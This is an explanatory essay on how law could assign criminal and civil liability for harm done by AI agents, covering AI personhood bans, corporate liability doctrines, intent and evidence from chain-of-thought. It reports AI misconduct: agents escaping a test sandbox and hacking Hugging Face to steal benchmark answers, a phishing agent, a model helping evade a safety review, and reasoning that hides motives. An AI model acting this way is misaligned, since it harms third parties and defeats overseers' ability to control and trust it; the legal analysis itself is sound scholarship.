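Four US states had banned AI personhood by November 2026: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. Higher counts include bills that have not become law. Tony Rost, in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), counts "at least nine" legislatures that had introduced or enacted bans. Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that it stalled in the Senate.

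Whether these states could still adopt the legal-actor proposal depends on how their bans are worded. Tennessee's law excludes AI, software and "any type of machine" from the word "person" throughout the state's code, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. Tennessee's theft statute applies to "a person," so an AI agent cannot commit theft there, and the legislature would have to write new duties that name AI agents. Utah forbids government bodies to grant AI systems legal personhood or recognise it, which arguably leaves room to give them duties alone. Wisconsin's AB 959, a bill from early 2026, would have ruled the proposal out by barring AI systems from holding any rights or responsibilities. States with these bans can still use a human-comparison test, because the defendant under that test is a company or a user.

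Sponsors' reasons for these bills included religious belief, child safety and the fear that companies would blame their software for harm, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a study of the bills in 12 states. The early bills, such as Idaho's ban, which became law before ChatGPT existed, were mainly a reaction against legal rights for rivers and other natural features.

Alexander and Caviola (2026) argue that the bans are premature. AI systems already had no rights or duties in these states, so the bans mainly stop judges from recognising any. A state might later want to give an autonomous agent a limited status so that someone could hold it accountable, and the state could address the clearer dangers with specific bans, such as one on AI voting. Rost objects that none of the laws has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing new scientific evidence, and suggests that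 states add a ten-year limit.

A mistaken ban would probably do less harm than these critics imply, because a legislature can repeal its own statute. A ban is also a simple way to stop a company from blaming its chatbot by calling it a person. But it does not determine which human should pay instead, and victims need to know that more than they need a ruling on what the chatbot is.

Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, tried to address part of this in September 2026. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that her proposal would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it as a shield from criminal liability. *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) explains that it targets people who use AI to carry out a crime. Courts would probably convict them already,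 since deliberately committing a crime through a machine is still a crime. The proposal would not help the phishing agent's victims, because the entrepreneur never intended a crime.

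## What corporate criminal liability shows, and what it depends on

A company has no body or mind of its own but can still commit crimes, which gives people who want to place legal duties directly on AI systems a precedent. O'Keefe and colleagues say their proposal is in keeping with earlier changes in the law, such as the invention of corporate personhood. Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, reportedly asked how anyone could expect a company to have a conscience when it had no soul to be damned and no body to be kicked. Courts have since found ways to deal with the missing mind, most of which involve finding a human who had the guilty intention and treating that intention as the company's.

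### An employee's crime becomes the company's

In the spring of 1904 the New York Central railroad charged 23 cents per 100 pounds to carry sugar from New York to Detroit, a rate it had published as federal law required. But two of its traffic managers had secretly agreed to refund five cents of that to keep a Detroit dealer from shipping his sugar by water. The Elkins Act of 1903 made such rebates a crime. A jury convicted the railroad and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy. The court fined Pomeroy $6,000 and the railroad $108,000.

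In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the railroad argued that its fine for paying rebates punished innocent shareholders, and that its board had never authorised the rebates and could not lawfully have done so. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments. Courts already made companies pay damages for wrongs that employees committed on the job, even against orders, and the justices thought that criminal liability went "only a step farther." They also reasoned that the laws against rebates had failed while prosecutors could punish only individuals, because the railroads kept the benefit.

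The Elkins Act required courts to treat employees' acts as the railroad's, but federal courts later applied the same rule to crimes whose statutes don't mention it. A company is now guilty of an employee's crime if the employee committed it within the scope of the job and meant, at least partly, to benefit the company, even if the company had forbidden the conduct. For example, a purchasing agent for Hilton Hotels in Portland threatened to stop buying from a supplier who would not contribute to a local tourism association, although his managers had told him not to. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld Hilton's antitrust conviction for the threat.

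### What several employees know between them

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. James McDonough went to the same branch of the Bank of New England 31 times between May 1983 and July 1984. On every visit he cashed two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena in 1985.

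In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the bank was guilty of a crime only if it had "willfully" failed to follow a reporting rule. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew through their work, so if one employee knew part of the rule and two others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this turned poor internal communication into a crime. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, approved the instruction because large companies routinely divide knowledge among their staff and could otherwise often plead ignorance.

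The jury convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers tried with him. Although this looks like the crime with no human criminal that supporters of AI duties need, the court pooled only employees' knowledge. It did not add several innocent intentions together to make a guilty one. The jurors could find willfulness if an employee had willfully failed to file a report or if the bank as an organisation had shown "flagrant" indifference to its duties, and they had evidence for both. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers had deliberately left a withdrawal unreported because McDonough was "a good customer," and other staff suspected that he was a bookmaker.

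Other courts have been wary of going even this far. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the government combine what different employees innocently knew to prove that a contractor had knowingly submitted false claims.

### From the directing mind to the senior manager

English courts started from a narrower rule, under which a company could be guilty only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" had committed the offence, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains in *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*. In practice this meant directors and a few others at the top. In a 1971 case, a Tesco supermarket had advertised cheap washing powder but charged a customer full price, because the store manager had not noticed that the discounted packs had run out. The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among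 hundreds was not Tesco's directing mind, so Tesco could blame him as if he were an outsider.

The rule favoured large companies, where the people who commit offences are rarely the people in charge. It could also protect a company whose most senior executives faced charges. In 2018 English judges dismissed fraud charges against Barclays over money it had raised from Qatar during the financial crisis. They held that even the chief executive was not the bank's directing mind for that deal, because the board had kept the final decision.

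Parliament relaxed the rule for economic crimes from 26 December 2023, and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extended this to every offence from 29 June 2026. Under section 250, an organisation commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is "an individual who plays a significant role" in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to run them. The law firm Dechert takes this to include heads of finance, technology and compliance who don't sit on the board (*The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). Tesco's store manager probably still wouldn't count, since one shop is not a substantial part of the business. The section also covers companies incorporated abroad, so an American AI company could commit an offence through a senior manager who did any part of it in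 the UK.

The new rule is narrower than the American one because it doesn't cover offences by junior employees, but it is harsher in other ways. It applies whether or not the manager meant to benefit the company, and Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) warns that a company can be liable for an offence even if it was the victim. The company also can't defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions. That defence is available for a separate offence, in force since September 2025, which makes large organisations liable if they fail to prevent fraud by employees and others who work for them.

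The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 doesn't require a guilty individual. The prosecutor must show that the way the organisation managed its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of its duty of care, and that senior management played a substantial part in the breach. Chambers' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* treats this test as demanding and expects section 250 to offer an easier route where one senior manager was personally guilty of manslaughter. The 2007 Act still matters more for AI, because liability under it depends on how the organisation managed its activities rather than on what any one person was thinking.

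### Letting jurors infer what the company intended

Mihailis Diamantis, who co-wrote the 2017 paper against electronic persons, thinks courts are wrong to treat a company as a collection of individual employees. In *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016), he proposed that jurors treat a corporate defendant much as they treat a human one, by looking at what the company did as a whole and inferring from the circumstances what it knew and intended. He relied on cognitive science research finding that people already think about groups this way. For example, it sounds natural to say that a carmaker knew its brakes were faulty.

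Under his rule, the jurors in the Bank of New England case would not have needed to add up what the tellers knew. The bank's own manual told staff to treat a customer's multiple transactions as one if they totaled $10,000 or more. A memo in May 1983 reminded branch managers and head tellers of the duty to report, and an auditor discussed it with both tellers who later stood trial. The bank then handed over the cash 31 times and filed nothing. Jurors who saw a person behave like that could easily conclude that the person knew of the duty to report and chose to ignore it.

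Diamantis's rule could also help some defendants. Hilton might have escaped conviction, because jurors could have decided that a company whose managers forbade the threat did not intend it. The rule's main risk is hindsight, because large organisations cause a lot of harm through disorganisation, which jurors who know the outcome can mistake for a plan.

### Fines that are too large to pay

Punishing a company is a separate problem from convicting it. In a 1981 article whose title borrows Thurlow's complaint, the American law professor John Coffee argued that fines often cannot deter companies.

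Suppose a company worth $20 million can make $3 million by fixing prices, and has a one in ten chance of being caught. A fine would have to exceed $30 million to make the crime unprofitable on average. But a court can collect at most the company's $20 million, so the expected cost of the crime is at most $2 million, less than the $3 million gain. Raising the maximum fine to $50 million would change nothing. In general, no fine can deter the crime if the chance of detection is lower than the gain divided by the company's wealth, which here is 15%.

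A fine of $20 million would also close the company. Its shareholders would lose their investment and its workers would lose their jobs, though few of them knew about the price-fixing. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had about 28,000 employees in the United States when prosecutors charged it in 2002 with obstructing an investigation into Enron, its client. The firm collapsed within months. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, too late to help its former employees.

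Coffee suggested that courts make a convicted company issue new shares to a fund for victims of crime. The company would keep its cash and workers, and its existing shareholders would own a smaller part of it. The fund would benefit from the company's future profits, so the penalty could be larger than the cash the company had on hand.

Coffee doubted that managers and companies want the same things. A sales manager who will lose his job if he misses a target may fix prices even if a conviction would badly hurt the company. A fine works only if the people who lose money from it can change what such managers do, for example by replacing directors or rewriting the bonus scheme. The penalty has to affect people because the company itself feels nothing. Coffee's problem would be most severe for an entity with few assets and nobody behind it who would lose money from a fine and could change what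 it does.

### The people who answer for idols and rivers

The economist Shruti Rajagopalan argues that this dependence on humans is much older than the modern company. In a July 2026 paper, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, she writes that non-human legal persons have for two millennia acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace."

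The first example is the Roman *universitas*, a body such as a town or guild that owned property in common and appointed someone to conduct its lawsuits. In Indian law, a Hindu idol can own a temple's land, which a human manager called a shebait looks after. A waqf, an Islamic charitable endowment, has a similar manager, whom a court can remove. In 1925 the Privy Council, then the highest court for British India, ruled on a Calcutta family's dispute over whether one member could move the family idol to his own house. It ruled that the idol's wishes counted, and it wanted a person with no stake in the dispute to speak for the idol in court. When the usual manager has a conflict of interest, the court finds another human to represent the idol.

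Rivers fit the pattern too. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) lists New Zealand's Whanganui River and India's Ganges among the natural objects that some jurisdictions have made legal persons so that human guardians can protect them. The Whanganui has had two guardians since 2017, one chosen by the government and one by the river's Māori peoples. The Ganges had no willing guardians. An Indian state court declared the river a person in 2017 and named senior officials as its guardians. The state government appealed, partly because it was unclear whether those officials would have to pay for flood damage, and the Supreme Court suspended the ruling.

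Rivers and idols are weak precedents for imposing duties, however, because their personhood exists mainly to protect them. Leibo and colleagues explain that in Māori legal thought the Whanganui River has already fulfilled its duty by existing. The company is the only one of Rajagopalan's examples that regularly stands trial.

Unlike an idol, which can do nothing without its shebait, an AI agent can act without anyone in that role. Rajagopalan is concerned with agents that have no identifiable developer or user, not those that one firm builds and runs or those whose developer and user are separate but known. Rajagopalan argues that making such an agent a legal person would supply "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation," so a lawsuit could name the agent but nobody would answer it. Rajagopalan would instead borrow from the rules for ships, aircraft and lorries,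 which require operators to register, show that they can pay for harm, and stop if the authorities suspend them.

Ships are also the best evidence against the argument. In maritime law, a creditor who cannot find a ship's owner can sue the ship itself, and the court can seize and sell it. Leibo and colleagues extend this reasoning to AI systems that outlive their owners, and suggest giving such systems a form of personhood directly. Victims would then get some money if the system had any. But ships don't make decisions, and nobody expects the sale of one to deter others. The history also can't prove that only humans could ever hold these offices, because nothing else has been able to until now.

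### When no human formed the intent

Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes how OpenAI agents did well on a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 by stealing the answers. They escaped from their closed test environment, found an internet connection and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pearson calls this "a crime, certainly," and it would be if a human had done it. American law punishes whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization," but if nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in or expected them to, it is hard to say who did that.

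The New York Central rule makes a company criminally liable for an employee's crime, so it would not help a prosecutor when an AI system acted and no employee committed a crime. Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI* points out the same gap in employers' liability for torts.

Pooling employees' knowledge would help a little more. Suppose one engineer knew that the test environment had a route to the internet, another knew that agents had tried to escape from earlier tests, and a third knew that Hugging Face held the answers. A court could treat OpenAI as knowing all three facts. This might be enough for an offence of ignoring an obvious danger, but it would not prove intent, because a company can know that its agents might break in without intending them to.

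The UK's new rule has a more basic limit, because a senior manager must be "an individual," which in British statutes means a human being. If an AI system ran all of a company's research, its acts could never count as a senior manager's. The company would also have fewer human managers whose offences could make it guilty. Parliament spent years trying to remove the advantage that large companies had under the old rule, and a company could now get a similar advantage by automating its management.

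In a 2020 article, *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis argued that the law should sometimes treat a company as intending the decisions its automated systems reach, because those systems now do part of its thinking. On this view, OpenAI could have intended the break-in. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, give a reason not to worry that such intent is a fiction. They argue that intent in law has never simply described what was in somebody's mind, and that courts in many fields, including corporate and criminal law, routinely infer it, impute it or make it up.

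This is true, but convicting OpenAI would require a larger fiction. Pomeroy meant to refund the five cents, and the Supreme Court pretended only that his purpose was also the railroad's. A court that convicted OpenAI would also have to pretend that there was a purpose. The result could be harsh too, since a company could be guilty of intending something its whole staff had worked to prevent. Hilton was in nearly that position in 1972, though its purchasing agent had acted knowingly.

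The rules about how an organisation manages itself are the easiest to apply to AI agents. The judge in the Bank of New England case told jurors to consider the bank's policies, its efforts to inform staff and check that they complied, and its response to warnings. Jurors could ask the same things about OpenAI: whether it had tested the closed environment, whether anyone was watching the agents, and what it did after earlier escapes. They would not have to decide whether an agent can intend anything. But such rules cover only serious mismanagement. If a careful company's agent still breaks into a server, the company has committed no crime, and Hugging Face would have to rely on a civil claim.

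Fines also work when a company acts through AI agents, as long as people own the company and it has money to lose. The agents that broke into Hugging Face don't need to fear a fine on OpenAI if OpenAI's managers fear it and spend more on containing the next test. Managers can also be personally liable for what they do on a company's behalf, and Blycha and colleagues think the law can enforce anything against companies only because of this link to identifiable humans.

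Some proposals would break the link between corporate fines and human owners. Pearson reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed this summer to let AI agents own, manage and be responsible for their own companies, so a fine on one of these companies might not cost any person money. The algorithmic corporations that Arbel and colleagues have designed for AI systems would each have a human owner on record, who would still lose money if the corporation were fined.

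## Duties that depend on a state of mind

When an offence requires a state of mind and an AI agent does something that nobody at the company intended, a court must either find that state of mind in the agent or apply a rule that doesn't require one.

Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with an easier version of this problem in 2020 (Ashton, 2021, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*). A cryptocurrency exchange called Quoine briefly lost its market data, and a trading program belonging to the firm B2C2 made trades at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and to justify this it had to show that B2C2 knew the other side was making a mistake. Because programs had made the trades, the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known when setting the price nine months earlier, and Quoine lost. Looking to the programmer's knowledge made sense because the program was deterministic,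 meaning that the same input always led to the same output, but it makes less sense for an agent that worked out its own plan.

### Four levels of blame

Many American states base their criminal law on the *Model Penal Code*, a template for legislatures published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), the code's provisions on culpability have had more influence than any other part. New Jersey, for example, has enacted them almost word for word.

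A nurse injects a patient with ten times the prescribed dose of morphine, and he dies. If his death was her "conscious object," perhaps because he had left her money, she acted purposely and the crime is murder. If she only wanted him quiet for the night but was aware that the dose was practically certain to kill him, she acted knowingly, which is also murder. If she noticed that the vial might be the concentrated kind and used it anyway because she was in a hurry, she acted recklessly, and the crime is usually manslaughter. If she never looked at the label, she may have acted negligently, which would make the crime negligent homicide. Recklessness and negligence both require a gross departure from normal standards. If the manufacturer had put the wrong label on the vial, she probably committed no crime.

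A nurse who kills a patient deliberately and one who does so by accident may make the same movement, so a statute that described only the act would cover both murder and accident. Fraud raises the same difficulty, since an honest car seller and a dishonest one can publish identical advertisements.

An AI agent that controls a hospital's infusion pumps could give the same overdose. The Code defines an act as "a bodily movement," so read literally, it would not count this as one. A legislature could fix that with a one-line amendment. The levels of culpability are harder to fix, because purpose, knowledge and recklessness all require the defendant to be conscious or aware of something. Negligence doesn't, but it still assumes a defendant who "should be aware" of the risk. When a statute names no state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness. So a legislature that only added AI agents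 to the list of possible offenders would raise the question of machine awareness in nearly every crime.

### Replacing intent with a standard of conduct

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would mostly avoid asking about an AI program's state of mind. They think current programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a rule requiring intent could shield people who cause harm by using them. Where the law asks whether a human acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program took reasonable care. Where the law already holds humans to a higher standard, as it does trustees, they would apply that standard to people who use a program for the job.

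The best argument for treating AI programs differently is that the law's reasons for protecting people who meant no harm don't apply to them. In the United States, a politician who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Otherwise, people would say less for fear of being sued over an honest mistake. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court gave a similar reason for requiring prosecutors to prove that a person accused of making online threats had some understanding that the messages were threatening. An AI program has no liberty to protect, and it doesn't censor itself out of fear of a lawsuit.

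The company that runs the program might still restrict it for fear of being sued. Critics of New York's chatbot bill expected companies to remove useful features for this reason. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law has generally not protected speech more for the sake of listeners than for the sake of speakers. That is a reason not to give chatbots more protection than people, but their proposal gives chatbots less.

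Ayres and Balkin also propose that, where necessary, the law should presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does. The phishing agent's victims foreseeably lost money, so a court would presume that the agent meant to take it. If the law then treated that intent as the developer's, the victims would win. Under a test of reasonable care they might lose, as they might in an ordinary negligence suit. Ayres and Balkin discuss only defamation and copyright in detail, and choose reasonable care for both. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, they would ask whether its designers had chosen the training data, filtered the output and tested the model with proper care, rather than compare the chatbot to a careless journalist.

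English law once made a similar presumption about people. In *DPP v Smith* (1960), the House of Lords held that a person intends the natural consequences of an act, as a reasonable person would foresee them. Parliament reversed this in 1967. Ashton reports the objection that the presumption blurred the line between murder and manslaughter, since someone who had never foreseen a death could be guilty of murder. The objection is weaker for an AI system, as long as the presumption leads only to compensation, not imprisonment.

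O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could also drop the mental element and keep the act. For example, a person who makes a false or misleading written statement to obtain property commits a crime only if they know the statement is false or are reckless about it. For AI agents, the law could create a parallel offence, which O'Keefe and colleagues call "deceptive business practice*." An agent would commit it by making a false statement if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

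Replacing the mental state with a reasonable-person test works fairly well for fraud, because the buyer loses the same money whatever the agent was thinking. It works badly for homicide. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) discusses a robotic surgeon whose patient will certainly die without an operation and will probably die with one. If the robot operates and the patient dies, it has caused a death that a reasonable person would have expected, so it has committed "murder*", the version of murder defined by that test. The legislature would have to add an exception for medical treatment, and then for every other good reason to take a risk. The Code's definition of recklessness already handles these cases by requiring the risk to be unjustifiable, but adding that requirement to a reasonable-person test would make the new offence look a lot like negligence.

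Gervais and Nay keep the word "intent" but treat it as a tool for allocating responsibility. They start from contract law. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who said he had signed away his farm as a joke had to sell it, because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to take him seriously. They propose that courts weigh five factors before treating an AI system's conduct as intentional:

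- how independently the system acted
- whether it kept to its goal despite obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is

The same conduct could then count as intentional in a tort case but not in a criminal one.

Only independence and persistence are evidence of what the system was aiming at. A chatbot doesn't become more purposeful because its users are children or because engineers can't explain it. Those are reasons to make a company pay, which a legislature could do by imposing strict liability. Contract law is also the easiest area for this argument. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had taken spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them, because the trial judge had not let the jury consider whether he honestly thought they were abandoned.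 His guilt depended on what he believed, however the taking looked to other people. Gervais and Nay accept that criminal law is harder, and would prosecute people who recklessly deployed the machine rather than look for a guilty mind in it.

### Testing what an agent was aiming at

O'Keefe and colleagues think a court could often find a state of mind in the agent itself, because many of the mental states the law refers to are plausibly defined by their function. On this view, intending something largely means being disposed to do what brings it about and avoid what would prevent it, and a machine could have that disposition without feeling anything. They suggest that courts look for states of mind in outward signs, the agent's written reasoning, and findings from interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally.

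Outward signs include the agent's instructions and how its developer trained it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest treating an AI agent as knowing any information it was given for the task, much as the law treats a company as knowing what is in its own records. Courts could apply this rule easily, but it would sometimes be harsh. An agent given a 600-page file would be treated as knowing that a footnote on page 412 contradicted its sales pitch, even if the footnote had no effect on what it wrote.

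Ward and colleagues define intention formally, in a way that avoids questions about consciousness. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action, once guaranteed to produce that outcome, would be just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and also destroys Alice's car.

Suppose the insurance pays £10,000 and the garage is worth £4,000 to Bob, so the fire leaves him £6,000 better off. If he were sure to get the insurance money without a fire, he would keep the garage and be £10,000 better off, so he would no longer want to burn it. Under the definition, he therefore intended to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, Bob would still gain £6,000 from the fire and nothing without it. He would still light it, so he did not intend to destroy the car. Ward and colleagues refine the definition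 for people who act for several reasons at once, such as a donor who wants to help others, look generous and pay less tax, but would keep the money if only one of these were on offer.

The definition of intent is narrower than criminal law's. Ashton gives the example of someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance and knows that the passengers will almost certainly die. Their deaths are a side effect, like Alice's car, but the law can treat the bomber as a murderer. English lawyers call this oblique intent, and it roughly matches acting knowingly under the Model Penal Code. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) proposes a formal definition for it, because a narrow definition can excuse unacceptable outcomes as unintended. Side effects matter a lot for AI agents because Ashton expects them to do harm more often while pursuing another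 goal than by aiming at it.

Ward and colleagues also turned their definition into a test of behaviour, which checks whether a system still acts the same way when an outcome is already guaranteed. In one example, a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin, and it told them to get emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 said yes to the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended the user to get help, because its answer changed once help was coming.

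Another trial gave an unreliable result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have changed how it balanced being helpful against avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than tell GPT-4 that the user already had the knowledge.

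A court could test the phishing agent the same way, by running it again with the income already guaranteed from honest sales. If the agent stopped sending the emails, that would be evidence that it had sent them to get the money. The investigators would have to avoid revealing to the agent that the emails were the issue.

Gervais and Nay tested whether AI agents show the signs from which courts infer intent in people. In their first experiment, an agent had to build a small web service that checks who is logging in. While the agent worked, the test environment withheld software it needed, denied it access to files, created network port conflicts and corrupted its settings. They ran fifty trials, with the failures in random order and of varying severity. They recorded how many approaches the agent tried, how long it persisted, and whether it succeeded, mentioned earlier failures or switched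 to a different goal.

The agent did not switch goals in any of the fifty trials. When it stopped, it acknowledged what was blocking it and did not substitute an easier task. It almost never repeated a failed command. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of failure occurred at once than when the failures were mild. Gervais and Nay think this was because it abandoned the broken tools, sometimes changing programming languages or writing the missing parts itself. In several trials they counted as "gave up," the agent still wrote complete code, but the code could not run in the damaged environment.

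In the second experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence one hundred times. The buyer's instructions were to minimise cost, maximise flexibility and get access to the source code. The seller's were to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a script. Every negotiation ended in agreement, usually in fewer than half the exchanges allowed. The agents opened with extreme offers, traded concessions, and cited budget ceilings and cost constraints that nobody had given them. Gervais and Nay conclude that courts can't dismiss such behaviour as merely mechanical when they would infer intent from similar behaviour in a person.

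Neither experiment had a human comparison group, so they can't show whether people would have changed goals or bluffed more often than the agents did. Persistence is also weaker evidence of intent in a machine than in a person. A burglar who tries three windows and then the back door risks arrest each time and could have gone home, so he clearly wanted to get in. Developers train coding agents to finish tasks, and trying another route carries no obvious risk for the agent. The researchers had also given the agent its goal. Sticking to it shows that the agent follows instructions well, but the hard legal cases involve harm that nobody asked for.

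The invented budgets look more like evidence of deceit, but the agents' instructions set no budget, so the buyer may have made up a plausible figure, as an actor would, with no true figure to hide. Researchers could check this by telling the buyer it had $500,000 to spend and seeing whether it claimed a limit of $200,000. Even that false claim might not be fraud, because human buyers routinely bluff about their limits and courts often treat such bluffing as ordinary bargaining.

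Claude Code also built and ran both experiments and did the first evaluation of the results, with little human steering. Gervais and Nay present this as further evidence of how autonomously AI systems can act. It is also a reason to check the results by hand, especially the count of zero goal changes, because deciding whether an agent has changed its goal takes some judgment.

### What the agent wrote down

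Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. A court could use this text as evidence of a model's state of mind, although it may leave out what determined the answer. For example, if the phishing agent wrote that its emails would trick people into handing over their passwords, the court would have something close to a confession.

The usual way to check whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful to how it reached its answer is to plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C, and see whether the model changes its answer to C and mentions the hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint in 2025 and found that when models used a hint, they mentioned it well under 20% of the time. Further training improved this only up to a point.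 *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in later work, models trained to reason were more faithful than others but still far from perfect.

Similarly, a hiring agent could reject a candidate because of her surname, then write three sensible paragraphs about her lack of experience. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a model may produce plausible legal reasoning that hides biases it learned from its training data.

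A model's silence about a motive is therefore poor evidence that the motive was absent. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can flag bad behaviour but can't rule it out, and O'Keefe and colleagues similarly warn against inferring innocence from a clean chain of thought. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites research suggesting that a model may omit a hint because it had limited room to write, so the omission need not mean its reasoning is unfaithful. Even then, the omission is no better as evidence for the defence. American courts already treat people's statements asymmetrically, since a prosecutor can generally use a defendant's earlier admission, but defendants usually can't rely on their own earlier denials.

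Incriminating reasoning can also be unreliable evidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. In such cases, the reasons it gives may have played no part in the decision. This matters most when a prosecutor has to prove purpose. To prove knowledge, it may be enough that the agent wrote that a statement was false before sending it to the victim, even if writing this didn't affect what it did next.

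The same paper notes evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. If so, courts could trust that reasoning more in a case about a long fraud, where the agent has to keep track of what it has told each victim, than in a case about a single false sentence in a chat.

Interpretability research might one day let investigators examine what happens inside a model instead of relying on its written reasoning. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) already found that the written reasoning does not always mention concepts that influence the answer inside the model. But current tools do little to explain a particular decision.

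In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the record of another model's odd behaviour and asked it to predict whether a specific change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. They then let it use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions. Similar tools had helped in earlier tests, but researchers had deliberately trained the models in those tests to hide something.

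Running the model again worked much better. In 26 of 30 attempts, a model called Gemma gave the wrong range for the numbers a piece of code would produce. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b," it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. An investigation like this costs about one or two dollars. In another case, a model was willing to help an employee secretly get round a safety review, and the researchers traced this to an instruction to be direct, honest and bold.

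Investigators could run the phishing agent again with one fact changed at a time, as long as the company had kept the same model, instructions and memory. Nobody can do this with a human defendant. But finding what caused an action doesn't show that the agent intended it. The parameter names caused Gemma's mistake, and nobody would say that Gemma meant to get the answer wrong. Investigators would learn more about intent by changing the outcomes the agent could expect, as Ward and colleagues did, than by changing the wording it is given.

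### Jurors can't see human minds either

In 1981 a soldier named Alistair Moloney shot his stepfather dead with a shotgun after a family party. He said they had been competing to see who could load and fire faster, and that he had not aimed. The trial judge told the jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see what he intended, so they had to decide from what he did and said. The jury convicted him of murder. In 1985 the House of Lords replaced the conviction with one for manslaughter, because the judge had misdirected the jury on intent.

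O'Keefe and colleagues, as well as Gervais and Nay, argue that if jurors infer human intent from conduct, courts can draw similar conclusions about AI agents. Rhode Island's proposed presumption, which gave an AI system the state of mind of a human who did something similar, rested on much the same idea. This argument is a good answer to the claim that courts need direct access to a mind before they can find intent.

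The same conduct may not be equally good evidence of a state of mind in a person and in an AI system. Ashton argues that people are good at judging what other people should know or do, but that this ability probably disappears when they judge algorithms. The made-up court decisions in the New York lawyers' brief, for instance, would be much stronger evidence of dishonesty in a person than in a language model. Jurors could learn which signs are reliable in AI systems, perhaps with help from experts, but they would have to learn this for each kind of system and again as the systems changed.

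The argument also assumes that there is a state of mind to infer. Moloney either meant to kill or seriously injure his stepfather or he didn't, so the jury could be right or wrong about it. If an AI agent has no state of mind, a court that "infers" one is making a policy decision about who should bear the loss. Gervais and Nay are comfortable with that, and it seems fine when the result is an order to pay compensation, but it is harder to accept a prison sentence for a person who had no such intention.

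If intention is a disposition to bring something about, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, then there is a fact for the court to find, and re-running the agent could provide better evidence than Moloney's jury had. The jury could never find out whether he would have fired with nobody in front of the gun, but a court could test whether the phishing agent would still have lied if honest sales had made the same money. It would learn much less by re-running a chatbot that invented a criminal record in a single reply, because even if the chatbot did it again in 26 of 30 attempts, the court still wouldn't know whether it had internally represented the record as false.

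## Reasonable care, and the example of driverless cars

A court can find negligence without finding a state of mind. It compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done in the same position, so in principle it can judge a machine's conduct too. Driverless cars are the best test of this so far, because they do a job that humans also do, under traffic laws written for human drivers.

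### The reasonable person

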